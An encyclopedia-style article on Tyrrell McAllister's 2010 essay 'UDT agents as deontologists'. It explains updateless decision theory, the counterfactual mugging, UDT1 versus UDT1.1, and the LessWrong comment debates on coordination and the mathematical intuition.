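# "UDT agents as deontologists": Tyrrell McAllister's reading of updateless decision theory

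## Updateless decision theory and the counterfactual mugging, 2009 to early 2010

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the programmer and cryptographer Wei Dai put forward in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A UDT agent bases its choices on weights over possible worlds, and nothing it observes changes those weights. In a problem called the counterfactual mugging, such an agent hands over $100 knowing it will get nothing in return. In June 2010, Tyrrell McAllister, a contributor to the forum, posted an essay that suggested picturing this agent as a deontologist, which cares only whether its act is right by a fixed standard. He wrote for readers who already knew some decision theory, a little moral philosophy and the details of Dai's proposal.

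### Choosing under uncertainty, and judging acts

Normative decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the standard version with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. The acts are taking it and leaving it. The states, which the agent cannot control, are rain and no rain. The outcomes are ending up dry and unencumbered, dry and encumbered, or wet. Suppose these outcomes have utilities of 10, 8 and 0, and the chance of rain is 10%. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, while taking it guarantees 8, so the agent should leave it.

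New information normally changes the expected utilities. If the agent sees dark clouds and raises the chance of rain to 60%, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella falls to 4 and taking it becomes the better act. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor AlephNeil (2010) calls this procedure "naive" decision theory. The agent starts with a prior probability for each state, multiplies it by how likely the evidence is in that state, rescales the results to add up to 1, and picks the act with the highest expected utility under the new probabilities. UDT leaves out this revision of the probabilities, which is called Bayesian updating.

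The contrast between consequentialists and deontologists comes from ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes consequentialists as judging a choice solely by the states of affairs it brings about. Deontologists hold that other things can make a choice right or wrong, above all whether it conforms to a moral norm. For a classic utilitarian, who is one kind of consequentialist, having made a promise matters only because of what will happen if it is broken, such as other people's unhappiness, whereas a deontologist can treat the promise itself as a reason to keep it. If a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs, and nothing else is at stake, a simple consequentialist must approve, but most deontologists forbid the killing whatever the benefit.

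Some positions are close to the border between consequentialism and deontology. A consequentialist may count kept duties among the good outcomes, and remains a consequentialist as long as the aim is to produce as much of that good as possible. Others judge rules by their results and acts by the rules, so an act can be right even if a different act would have had a better result on that occasion.

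### Omega's offer

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, published the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* in March 2009. A being called Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega had decided to ask you for $100 in that case. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would pay the $100 on tails. Omega is completely honest and can work out what you would do if asked, even when it never asks. Your choice affects nothing else in the world.

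Nesov also rules out several obvious reasons to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying would not benefit you. The coin is deterministic, so you cannot suppose that it landed heads in a sizeable share of quantum-mechanical parallel worlds. You learn of the game only after the toss, so you could not have committed yourself beforehand by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused to pay.

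| What you do when asked | If heads | If tails | Expected gain before the toss | Expected gain after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figure of $4,950 is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100. An agent that updates on hearing that the coin fell tails gives heads a probability of 0, so it values paying at 0 × 10,000 − 1 × 100 = −$100 and refuses. A larger prize would not change this, because it would still be multiplied by zero. Omega foresees the refusal and gives such an agent nothing on heads, so the agent averages $0 over the two possible coin results, while an agent that pays averages $4,950.

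LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the problem as dynamic inconsistency, a conflict between what an agent wants at one time and what it wants at another. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory rates it by what one should expect on learning that the agent had done it. Agents following either of these two leading theories refuse to pay after tails, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked early enough. For example, suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent. A causal agent agrees to pay if asked before the scan but refuses if asked afterward, even if nobody has yet revealed the coin, because it can no longer affect the scan. Either theory may still recommend paying if the agent suspects that it is the simulation inside Omega's prediction.

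The refuser's poor average may or may not count against its way of deciding, and academic philosophers were debating a closely related question at the time. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had presented cases in which agents who cannot bind themselves follow standard decision theory through a series of choices to disaster. They still defended the theory, arguing that a disaster doesn't count against a rule if the rule leads to it only when agents cannot bind themselves. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) argues against that defence. Applied to Nesov's problem, the defence would excuse the refuser, because it would have done well if it had signed a contract in time. Without the defence, there would have to be some other justification for the $4,950 that the refuser forgoes on average.

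### UDT1: choosing an output

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) builds its theory by putting the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S. S takes an input X, which contains all of the AI's memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. If S returns Y on X, every program that runs S on X receives Y, and any subroutine logically equivalent to S also returns Y on X, wherever it runs. An accurate prediction of S depends on S in the same way, even if Omega made the prediction long ago. The prediction and the choice agree because both follow from the same computation, without any signal travelling back in time.

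Dai then treats the physical universe as another program that contains S somewhere. Since the AI may not know which program its universe is, its designers give it preferences over a list of such programs.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a technical note whose surviving version dates from 2011, sets the theory out more formally. Besides the inputs and outputs that are possible for it, a UDT1 agent needs the following:

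- a list of world programs P1, P2, and so on, each a way the world might be;
- for each world program, the execution histories it might produce, so far as the agent or its writers know. A sequence E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ picks one history for every program on the list;
- a utility function U, which gives a number U(E) to each such sequence as a whole;
- a "mathematical intuition" M. The value M(X, Y, E) is the probability that every program Pi would run as Ei if the agent returned Y on receiving X. For any given X and Y these probabilities add up to 1.

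On receiving X, the agent computes for every possible output Y

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest total. The sum runs over all the sequences E, including those parts of them that describe worlds in which the agent never receives X.

The agent therefore uses the input to work out where its choice takes effect, which is different from how the naive recipe uses evidence. Dai notes that the agent may find that some world programs never run it on X and do not otherwise depend on its answer. It can leave those programs out of the comparison, because they add the same amount whatever it does, but it never sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest.

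On ordinary problems, updateless decision theory recommends the same choices as updating. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. As someone draws each ball, the agent must state the probability that it will be red, under a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to give the proportion of red among the balls still in the urn, as a Bayesian would: 5/10 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red. The two methods can recommend different choices when something in a world that the agent's observations have ruled out depends on what the agent does.

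The specification of UDT1 had a large gap because nobody had said how M should work. Dai called reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics an open problem, and described expected utility maximization as a placeholder for the right way to handle that uncertainty. A second open problem was how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. McAllister adds that M only has to supply the probabilities and does not need full access to the world programs' source code.

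The mugging is simple enough that the gap doesn't matter. Dai coded it as a short program, with Nesov's heads and tails swapped. Nesov's version has two world programs, P1, where the coin lands heads, and P2, where it lands tails. Dai allows that a probability for each world and a utility function within each world can replace the general U when preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another. We can therefore give each world a prior weight of 0.5, fixed when the agent was built, and set utility equal to dollars gained. The input X is "tails, and Omega wants $100".

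If the output is "pay", M gives probability 1 to the sequence in which the agent receives $10,000 in P1 and loses $100 in P2. The utility of that sequence is 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950. If the output is "refuse", M gives probability 1 to the sequence in which the agent neither gains nor loses money in either world, which has utility 0, so the agent pays. This result does not require a perfect predictor. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q whichever way the agent decides, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q exceeds 0.505.

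Whether paying is the better policy depends on the prior weights. A commenter under Nesov's post invented a rival to Omega called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. A policy of paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and one of refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Another commenter replied that Omega's existence is given in the problem, whereas No-mega remains wildly improbable. That reply is natural for someone who updates on having met Omega. A UDT agent doesn't update, so it can treat No-mega as less likely only if its prior already does, and Nesov's problem doesn't specify the prior weights beyond the fair coin.

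### UDT1.1: choosing a policy

Dai revised the theory in a post that the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 19 February 2010, after finding a case in which instances of a UDT1 agent with different inputs could fail to coordinate. In the revised version, UDT1.1, the agent evaluates whole policies. A policy f is a complete mapping from every input the agent might receive to an output. The mathematical intuition changes to match: M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E if the agent implemented f. The agent computes

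EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

for every policy it might be implementing, and takes the policy f* with the highest total. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X), the entry that f* contains for that input.

The agent does all its weighing in a calculation that does not involve the input. As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate an expected utility again; it could look up its answers in a table.

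In the mugging, the only entry that affects the money is the one for "tails, and Omega wants $100". Policies with "pay" in that entry are worth $4,950 and policies with "refuse" are worth $0, so the agent pays under UDT1.1, as it does under UDT1.

### The builder's reason and the agent's

Suppose a builder will collect whatever an agent earns and knows that Omega may one day turn up. An agent that pays earns $4,950 on average per encounter, and one that refuses earns nothing. The builder can therefore decide to build an agent that pays using ordinary expected utility, without any updateless reasoning.

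In a comment under his 2009 post, Dai tried to turn this into a decision rule for the agent itself: "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent would work out which answer its creator, given unlimited time and computing power, would have entered for X in a giant lookup table, and return it. One reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. A creator who programs the agent before Omega makes its prediction has a clear reason to make it pay, but another reader pointed out that if the prediction came first, a creator who counts only what the programming can cause would enter a refusal. Dai agreed that the agent would then refuse.

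The agent's own reason is much harder to find. When Omega asks for the money, the toss is over and the agent knows the result. One commenter under Nesov's post argued that you should want to be the sort of person who pays, because half the time that person gets $10,000, and that being such a person means paying when asked. A second commenter replied that the coin has already landed and that paying now does not improve one's chance of the prize. The first commenter explained why it is good to have been a payer before the toss, but gave the second no reason to hand over the money.

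AlephNeil's reason for paying rested on two metaphysical assumptions. The first is that every outcome of a random event occurs, each in its own parallel universe, and the second is that a person does not differ in principle from a functionally identical automaton. On these assumptions, Omega's prediction amounts to the same player making the same move in the other branch, and the mugging becomes an ordinary gamble with a large net gain across the two branches. This gives the agent something to care about, provided it accepts the metaphysics. Nesov had made the coin deterministic to block at least the quantum-mechanical version of this argument.

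An agent that believes in a single actual world, in which the coin fell tails, can follow Dai's calculation and confirm that "pay" scores 4,950 and "refuse" scores 0. It also knows that half of the calculation concerns a heads result that never happened, and that the $10,000 does not exist anywhere. It pays anyway, because paying scores higher. This leaves open what the agent could be thinking as it hands over the $100.

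## The 2010 essay: three accounts of what the agent is thinking

McAllister posted his essay on 10 June 2010, according to the list of linking posts under *Counterfactual Mugging*. Its original title was "UDT agents are deontologists". McAllister takes the builder's reason for making an agent that pays Omega and extends it to choices in general. He argues that a builder who will receive the resulting utility can do no better than to program the agent to follow UDT. Because the builder writes the program in advance, the program must rank acts using the probabilities the builder has at that time. McAllister calls the fixed computation that does this ranking the "act-evaluating function".

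The builder's reason does not explain what the agent is thinking as it pays. McAllister admits that asking this anthropomorphizes the agent, but he considers the question worthwhile for anyone who hopes to learn from UDT what people ought to do.

### Three ways to think about the other worlds

McAllister describes three ways to picture the agent's thinking and arranges them on a spectrum. In all three, the agent runs the same calculation and pays.

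On the equal-footing view, at one end of the spectrum, the agent regards all possible worlds as equally real. It thinks of itself as acting in all of them at once to get the most utility over the whole collection, which sometimes means making one world worse, such as the one in which Omega takes the $100. Worlds differ in importance only through their prior weights. McAllister believed this was roughly Dai's view, though he said he might be wrong.

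On the wide-concern view, the agent thinks that only one world is actual. The others are merely possible, but they still exist in some sense, and the agent cares about each of them as much as it did at the start. After paying, it is happy to know that Omega gave it $10,000 in a merely possible world.

The deontological view is at the other end, and McAllister wrote the essay to develop it. Here the agent thinks that only one world is actual and cares about nothing outside it. Within that world, it cares only whether its present act is right, meaning that the act maximizes the act-evaluating function. The agent is happy after paying because it did the right thing, and it doesn't care about the $100 it lost or the $10,000 it might have had.

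In these accounts, McAllister uses "actual world" to mean all the branches of the many worlds of quantum mechanics together. A different possible world is a different course that the quantum state of the whole universe might have taken. This matters because AlephNeil's defence of paying relied on parallel universes in which the coin lands heads. If those universes were quantum branches, they would be part of McAllister's actual world, so the $10,000 would be real and the agent would have an ordinary reason to pay. McAllister's three views deal with the harder case, in which the coin lands heads in no branch.

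### Believing tails while giving weight to heads

By ordinary standards, an agent that knows the coin fell tails should believe that heads is no longer possible. Yet the UDT calculation still multiplies the heads payoff by 0.5. On the equal-footing and wide-concern views, the 0.5 measures how much the agent cares about the heads world. The deontological agent doesn't care about the heads world, and it thinks that what it has learned rules that world out. It treats the 0.5 as part of the definition of a right act. It can therefore give heads a probability of 0 and a weight of 0.5 without contradicting itself, because only the probability is a belief about the coin.

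The agent's behavior in other situations fits this description. Suppose that after the payment a bystander offers the agent an even $10 bet that the coin fell tails. The bystander would have made no such offer after heads, and the agent's answer affects nothing in the heads world. Accepting therefore adds $10 in the tails world only, which raises the function's total by 0.5 × 10 = 5. The agent accepts, as anyone certain of tails would. It acts differently from someone certain of tails only when its answer affects the heads world, as its answer to Omega affects the prize there.

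McAllister argued in the comments that his view makes it easier to think of the agent as learning. He had no objection in principle to treating the agent as a consequentialist that cares about worlds it knows are not actual. But such an agent keeps considering world programs that would run it, even after it learns that those programs will never run, and he found it hard to say what it had learned. He acknowledged that this would not trouble someone who finds the idea of a program that never runs incoherent.

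This argument is much stronger against the equal-footing view than against the wide-concern view. An agent with wide concern can learn which world is actual without changing what it cares about. Such an agent would still take comfort in money it knows it never received, and the deontological view removes this oddity. McAllister acknowledged that, on the deontological view, the rightness of an act no longer depends only on its effects in the actual world, and the agent has no further justification for the other things that count. He accepted this because he found an agent with strange principles easier to understand than one that cares no more about the actual world than about the others.

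### A rule that requires maximizing

McAllister's agent is a deontologist whose only rule is to maximize. McAllister leaves the theory's mathematics alone, so the money in both worlds still enters the sum. His proposal is about why the agent acts on the result. The agent wants only to perform the act with the highest total, whereas a consequentialist wants the good outcomes that go into that total.

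One commenter described the agent as a robot that follows a "programmer-fed ruleset" and does what is right regardless of the consequences. McAllister said that this was about right. The summary fits the agent's attitude to consequences, but not the contents of its function, which adds up their utilities. The agent never considers why a high total should matter, although McAllister notes that its builders designed the function on conventional consequentialist grounds.

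### From "are" to "as"

McAllister later changed the title to "UDT agents as deontologists" to emphasize that he was describing a way to view these agents. He compared his proposal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires in order to make sense of what it does. Someone can say that a chess program wants to protect its queen without claiming that its code contains a desire. Similarly, McAllister did not claim that a UDT program contains a sense of duty, or that UDT gets anything wrong. The essay kept some of its stronger wording and still calls the agent "the ultimate deontologist".

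The comparison with Dennett's intentional stance is inexact. Dennett defends the stance largely because it predicts behavior well, often when a detailed physical account would be impractical. McAllister conceded that nobody needs the ideas of rightness and an actual world to predict what a UDT agent will do, because the formalism already settles that. He offered a narrative to make the agent's motives easier to grasp. How well it succeeds depends partly on the reader, since someone who finds it natural to care about merely possible worlds has little need of it.

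### The True Counterfactual Mugging

McAllister concludes from the deontological view that nobody can truly mug a UDT agent. The original problem is about dollars, but an agent may care about other things. He therefore borrows an idea from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs include everything the reader cares about. In a "True Counterfactual Mugging", Omega would ask the agent to give up utility. McAllister argues that the agent cannot do this, because whatever it chooses will turn out to have maximized its actual utility as well as its expected utility.

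Whether McAllister is right depends on what "utility" means. If it means the value of the act-evaluating function, paying is no sacrifice, since paying scores 4,950 and refusing scores 0. For a real sacrifice, Omega would have to ask for an act that scores lower than some alternative, and the agent would refuse. But the same is true of any agent that reliably maximizes something, if we measure its losses by the quantity it maximizes, so an agent that updates and keeps its $100 is just as safe from a true mugging. McAllister also says that the agent lives in the best of all possible worlds "no matter what it does", which is too strong. If a fault in the program made the agent refuse, it would score 0 instead of 4,950 and would have acted wrongly by its own standard.

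Utility can also mean how well the actual world goes, on the scale the builders used to value what happens in each world. Suppose the coin lands tails, and Omega asks for 100 units of this utility but would have given 10,000 on heads. The function still ranks paying above refusing, so the agent pays, and the actual world ends up 100 units worse than if the agent had refused. The deontological agent doesn't mind this loss, but builders who live in the tails world will bear it.

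Commenters on Nesov's problem had already considered sacrifices of this kind. In one version, Omega would have explained the secrets of friendly artificial general intelligence if the coin had come up differently, and now asks you to murder 15 people. One reader agreed to do it, assuming Omega was trustworthy. Another objected that anyone who seems to face such a choice has more likely gone insane. In reply, the objector was asked to imagine a world where Omega is known to exist and has long kept promises of this type. A UDT agent would comply if its function assigned enough value to the knowledge it might have received. On McAllister's account, the agent would then be satisfied, even though 15 people were dead and it had received nothing in return.

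One commenter asked whether a demand for utility doesn't "trivially define" the correct decision, and what the point of the exercise was. The objection is fair if utility means the function's value, because the agent's immunity then follows from the definition. Yudkowsky's version of the prisoner's dilemma changes the payoffs to things the reader cares about but keeps the conflict, since each player still does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. McAllister's version removes the conflict by giving the agent something to care about that paying Omega cannot harm.

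Another commenter questioned whether doing the right thing has to make the agent happy. An agent could, for example, always take the first option presented but react to results as a human would. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has placed $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a second one behind. This agent's choice would depend on the order in which the options were described, but it would be happy if it got the million. A UDT agent could likewise pay Omega because paying scores highest and still regret losing the $100. UDT specifies only how the agent chooses, so the contentment is McAllister's addition, and a regretful agent would fit the theory equally well.

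### Whether the view explains anything

Dai objected that any possible agent could be interpreted as caring only about maximizing a function built into it, so he didn't see how this reading helped anyone understand UDT in particular. McAllister first replied that the reading was meant to give an intuitive sense of what being a UDT agent might feel like, not to help with UDT as a decision theory. He then realized that Dai was probably asking why the reading suits UDT agents better than others, and gave a fuller answer. We can explain what an ordinary consequentialist does by what it thinks might happen in the actual world, with what probabilities and payoffs. That kind of explanation works for a UDT agent's builders but not for the agent itself, which seems to take account of worlds that it should know will never happen.

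On this answer, the deontological description fits every agent, but UDT agents need it more because the usual description fails for them. This defence is reasonable, but it applies only to problems in which updating would lead to a different choice. In Dai's urn example, a UDT agent states the same probabilities as a Bayesian. We can explain its answers by supposing that it wants a good score in the actual world, so the deontological description adds nothing there.

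Nesov complained that "rightness" was only a new label for the algorithm. He thought McAllister had put the whole agent in an opaque box and marked it as an officially approved way to compute. McAllister replied that his account instead had a socket, which takes a particular list of world programs, a utility function and the UDT formalism. Together these determine which act is right. When told that calling a decision right gives no guidance on designing algorithms, he answered that he had never claimed to give any.

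A third participant defended the word "right" more boldly, arguing that an algorithm concerned only with doing right takes its data solely from an internal list of what to do, so we can infer from the description that it is updateless. Immanuel Kant's ethics would fit, because Kant thought that considerations available before any experience should settle how to act in every situation. John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism would not, because it depends on how things turn out. Nesov's counterexample was an algorithm that adds one to whatever number it receives. Outputting that sum is the right thing for the algorithm to do, even though its output depends entirely on its input. The counterexample shows that calling an act right does not establish whether the agent updates. It does not affect McAllister's own defence, which relied on the failure of the usual explanation and not on any special meaning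 of "right". Nesov later connected deontology with how an updateless agent carries out its decisions, in a comment on Nathan1123's *Deontology and Tool AI* (2022).

Other objections concerned the idea of an actual world. One commenter held that a decision-making algorithm can care only about things accessible in its mind, and that the actual world is not among them. McAllister replied that he thought of both the agent and the universe as implementations of algorithms, not as the abstract algorithms themselves, and that he believed some algorithms never run. He did not argue for this, saying that a defence of realism would take him too far from his subject. The commenter was not persuaded, and maintained that an algorithm can use a description of possible worlds to interpret its observations but has no use for the concept of the actual one. They disagreed about whether being actual adds anything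 to a world beyond the program that describes it, and someone who thinks it adds nothing will see no problem for the deontological view to solve.

One reader raised a similar doubt about the difference between the equal-footing and wide-concern views. The reader saw it as a tag that the agent seems to attach to one world and then ignore, and asked why the agent would spend effort working out which world should have it. UDT's calculation supports this objection. In the mugging, the agent's answer affects the heads world as well as the tails world, because Omega's prediction depends on it. The agent must evaluate both worlds and never needs to know which is actual. The tag can matter only to what we imagine the agent believing and feeling. The same is true of everything that distinguishes the deontological view from the other two.

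Another comment pointed out that a UDT agent also considers worlds in which some remote digit of pi is 1, or 2, or 3, even after it knows the digit. Most of these worlds are impossible and would be missing even from the largest multiverse proposed by the physicist Max Tegmark, which contains every mathematical structure. Whether the agent keeps considering them depends on the mathematical intuition, which Dai left unspecified and which might rule out a history that contradicts a digit it has computed.

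The commenter raised a difficulty for the equal-footing view. Suppose Omega bases its offer on whether a certain digit of pi is even, instead of tossing a coin. If the agent knows that the digit is odd and still pays for the sake of the even case, then on the equal-footing view it is acting in a world where a false claim of arithmetic holds. The wide-concern view has a similar problem, since on that view the agent is pleased about money received in such a world. The deontological view handles this case better, because McAllister holds that an agent can use a counterfactual, such as the digit being even, as a step in working out which act is right without committing to any claim about what exists.

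## The dispute in the comments: probabilities, single acts and whole policies

McAllister opened his essay with the usual picture of a UDT agent, in which the agent cares about possible worlds according to how probable they seemed to its builders. In the comments, Nesov asked how this fitted with probabilities that depend on the agent's own decisions. The exchange led McAllister to narrow the scope of the essay. The discussion then turned to whether a UDT agent can choose one act at a time or has to choose a whole policy.

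### Two kinds of probability

The only explicit probabilities in UDT's formula come from the mathematical intuition M, and they depend on which output the agent is considering. In the mugging, M assigns the sequence of histories with the $10,000 prize a probability of 1 if the output is "pay" and 0 if it is "refuse". Builders can fix M's procedure, but they cannot give this sequence a single probability in advance.

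McAllister needed several attempts to find the fixed probabilities he had in mind. He first identified them with the results of the mathematical intuition, then with the execution histories, which are not probabilities at all. Dai's notation made this harder, because it used the letter P for both world programs and probability distributions, and Nesov misremembered it too. McAllister finally located the fixed probabilities inside the utility function. In a footnote added to *UDT agents as deontologists*, he restricted the essay to agents whose utility function has the form

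U(E1, E2, …) = Σ_i pr(Pi) × ui(Ei)

Here pr(Pi) is the prior weight of world program Pi, and ui measures how well that world goes, whatever happens in the others. Putting this into the UDT1 formula gives

EU_X(Y) = Σ_i pr(Pi) × Σ_Ei M_i(X, Y, Ei) × ui(Ei)

where M_i is the probability that Pi runs as Ei if the agent returns Y on X. The weights pr(Pi) are part of U, so they are fixed when the agent is built, while M_i still varies with the output. In the mugging, each world keeps its weight of 0.5 whether the agent considers paying or refusing.

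Nesov first objected that what McAllister described was not UDT, or even a decision theory. He withdrew this and apologized after McAllister explained the footnote. He added that the two kinds of probability deal with different kinds of ignorance. A list of world programs covers what the agent has not observed and where in the world it might be, while alternative histories of one program cover what the agent has not worked out about how that program runs. Nesov thought that separate probabilities for worlds make sense only when the agent is almost certain of its own location.

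Dai had allowed for utility functions that do not split in this way. Suppose an agent wants a species of frog to survive in at least one of two worlds, and its utility is 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. Saving the frogs in the first world then adds 1 if they die out in the second, but nothing if they survive there. Under McAllister's formula, saving them would add the same amount in both cases. No choice of weights and separate utilities can therefore describe this agent, and no fixed number measures how much it cares about the first world.

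The deontological view could still apply to the frog agent. U and M give every act a total, and the agent could care only about performing the act with the highest total. The footnote's restriction matters more for McAllister's account of the builder. A builder who will receive whatever utility arises in the actual world has a probability and a payoff for each world, which is the form in the footnote. Such a builder would have no reason to want an agent that stops protecting frogs here because they are safe in another possible world.

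### Dai's coordination problem

In the post that introduced UDT1.1, Dai imagined that Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose option A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

Dai argued that UDT1 fails here. A copy that receives input 1 must work out what its choosing A would imply about the other copy's choice. If it implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B, so the copies match and win nothing either way. If it implies that the other copy chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses A. Both options then seem to earn $10, so the first copy is indifferent and might as well choose A. The second copy reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they win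 nothing.

UDT1.1 avoids this by comparing four policies before it considers its input: A on both inputs, B on both, A on 1 and B on 2, or B on 1 and A on 2. The last two are equally good. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, say by choosing A on 1 and B on 2. The copy with input 1 then returns A, the copy with input 2 returns B, and each gets $10.

Some readers thought the problem was too easy to need a new theory. One had matched 1 with A and 2 with B, and hoped the other copy would think of the same pairing. Dai answered that anyone can find a way to win this game, but he wanted an algorithm that would handle every decision problem, including this one. He doubted that an agent could succeed by considering only the logical connections between its own choice and the other copy's. McAllister pointed out that UDT1.1's solution also has limits. If the copies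 had different source code, and Omega labelled them with a spade and a club instead of numbers, nothing would guarantee that they put the labels in the same order.

### Nesov's case for local choice

In the comments on McAllister's essay, Nesov argued that an agent could solve the problem without choosing a whole policy. He relied on an idea he called "ambient control", in which an agent's decision determines which statements about the agent are true and so influences every other fact that follows logically from them. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which facts these are, because it can discover the connections as it reasons.

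For a single decision, the agent would compare statements such as "in this situation I choose A" and "in this situation I choose B". Neither statement specifies what the agent does in other situations. That behavior would be part of the world it is reasoning about, so each of Dai's copies could treat the other as part of its environment.

Dai replied that UDT1 already worked this way and that he had abandoned it because of the coordination problem. Nesov thought Dai was wrong to assume symmetry. Suppose the first copy's program returns A. The statement that it returns B is then false, and anything follows from a false statement, so its consequences need not mirror those of returning A. An agent with limited computing power cannot settle such questions with certainty and must use probabilities, which need not be symmetrical either.

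Dai answered that something in the algorithm has to treat the two cases differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that did. Nesov replied that the inputs 1 and 2 are different, and that the asymmetry is hidden in the mathematical intuition, whose results depend on what the agent can prove with the resources it has. This weakens Dai's argument, because Dai had left the mathematical intuition unspecified and so could not show that every UDT1 agent fails. But Nesov had no account of the intuition that would make one succeed.

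Local choice would also have required much less computation. With two possible outputs and ten possible inputs, a UDT1 agent compares two options for the input it has received, while a UDT1.1 agent compares 2^10 = 1,024 policies. McAllister noted that an agent cannot assume any limit on how much it will remember, so the number of possible inputs, and therefore of policies, may be infinite. In that case, a search through all of them would never end, and there might be no best policy. Nesov replied that Dai's formula defines which decision is best but not how to compute it, and that a real agent could approximate the answer.

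Nesov also doubted that a policy, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, could represent a strategy that reacts to a series of events. Dai reminded him that each input includes the agent's entire memory, and Nesov accepted that this was enough.

### McAllister's winning agent

McAllister sided with Nesov and set out to show that a UDT1 agent can win Dai's game. In the notation of McAllister's technical note, there is one world program, which runs the agent twice. Run 1 receives the input 1 and run 2 receives the input 2. The world program has four possible histories:

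- E: both runs output A, total payoff $0
- F: run 1 outputs A and run 2 outputs B, total payoff $20
- G: run 1 outputs B and run 2 outputs A, total payoff $20
- H: both runs output B, total payoff $0

The agent's utility is the total payoff. McAllister then chose the mathematical intuition

M(1, A, F) = M(1, B, H) = M(2, A, E) = M(2, B, F) = 1

and set every other value to zero. Each run therefore expects the following:

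| | If it outputs A | If it outputs B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | F, $20 | H, $0 |
| Run 2 | E, $0 | F, $20 |

Run 1 outputs A and run 2 outputs B, so history F occurs and the agent collects $20. The symmetry that troubled Dai is gone, because in run 1 the agent assumes that run 2 will output B, and in run 2 it assumes that run 1 will output A.

Nesov called this "cheating" because McAllister had decided what the runs should do and then written a mathematical intuition that already contained the answer. Nesov said one could use the same method to "prove" that an agent makes the best choice in any situation, or the worst. For example, if run 1's values stay the same but run 2 also expects the other run to output B, so that M(2, A, G) = M(2, B, H) = 1, then both runs output A, each expecting $20, and they win nothing. McAllister's first draft had a similarly arbitrary entry, M(2, A, H) = 1. This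 is impossible because run 2 outputs B in H, yet the agent still made the right choices and won $20.

McAllister defended his construction as an existence proof. He argued that he did not have to explain where the mathematical intuition comes from, since Dai had not, and that he had shown that some UDT1 agents win the game. He was right about the second point, which refutes the claim that an agent must adopt UDT1.1 to win. But an existence proof cannot explain why an agent would have this mathematical intuition rather than a losing one, which is what Nesov wanted to know.

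### Three conditions

McAllister then looked for conditions on M that would force a win without mentioning which choices win. He proposed three:

- **Binary:** M is certain which history would follow from each output on each input.
- **Accuracy:** when a run expects a certain utility from the output it produces, the agent actually gets that utility.
- **Counterfactual accuracy:** suppose someone reached into the program and changed the output on one input, leaving the outputs on all other inputs alone. The history that would result must be the one M predicts for the changed output.

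M has 16 values in this game, one for each combination of an input, an output and a history. Half of them are zero, because neither run can output A in a history where it outputs B, or B in a history where it outputs A. McAllister worked through the possibilities for the rest and found that every function meeting his conditions wins.

A shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose both runs output A, for a payoff of $0. By accuracy, run 1 expects $0 from A. Changing only run 1's output to B would produce history G, so by counterfactual accuracy run 1 expects $20 from B. But then run 1 would have output B, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out both runs outputting B, so the runs must choose differently and collect $20. Two functions meet the conditions. McAllister's original construction leads to F, and the other function leads to G.

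These conditions require the two runs to be in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither run can do better by changing only its own choice. In Dai's game, every equilibrium in which the runs do not randomize is also a best outcome, but many other games have both good and bad equilibria.

In a test that does not come from the discussion, the two runs and their inputs stay the same, but the total payoff is $20 if both output A, $2 if both output B, and nothing if they differ. Let M(1, A, F) = M(1, B, H) = M(2, A, G) = M(2, B, H) = 1, with every other value zero. For each run, the expected payoff is $0 from A and $2 from B, so both output B and the total payoff is $2.

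This mathematical intuition meets all three conditions. It is certain about every history, and both runs get the $2 they expect. Changing only run 1's output would produce F, and changing only run 2's would produce G, as M predicts. A UDT1.1 agent that correctly predicts the result of each policy would compare $20 for A on both inputs, $2 for B on both, and $0 for either mixed policy. It would output A twice and earn ten times as much as the UDT1 agent. No options tie for best, so a tie-breaking rule would not help the UDT1 agent.

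McAllister had not been optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general, even with a tie-breaker, and he thought counterfactual accuracy might rule out every winning agent in some other game. In the test game, a winning function in which each run expects the other to output A does meet the conditions, but they fail because a losing function meets them too.

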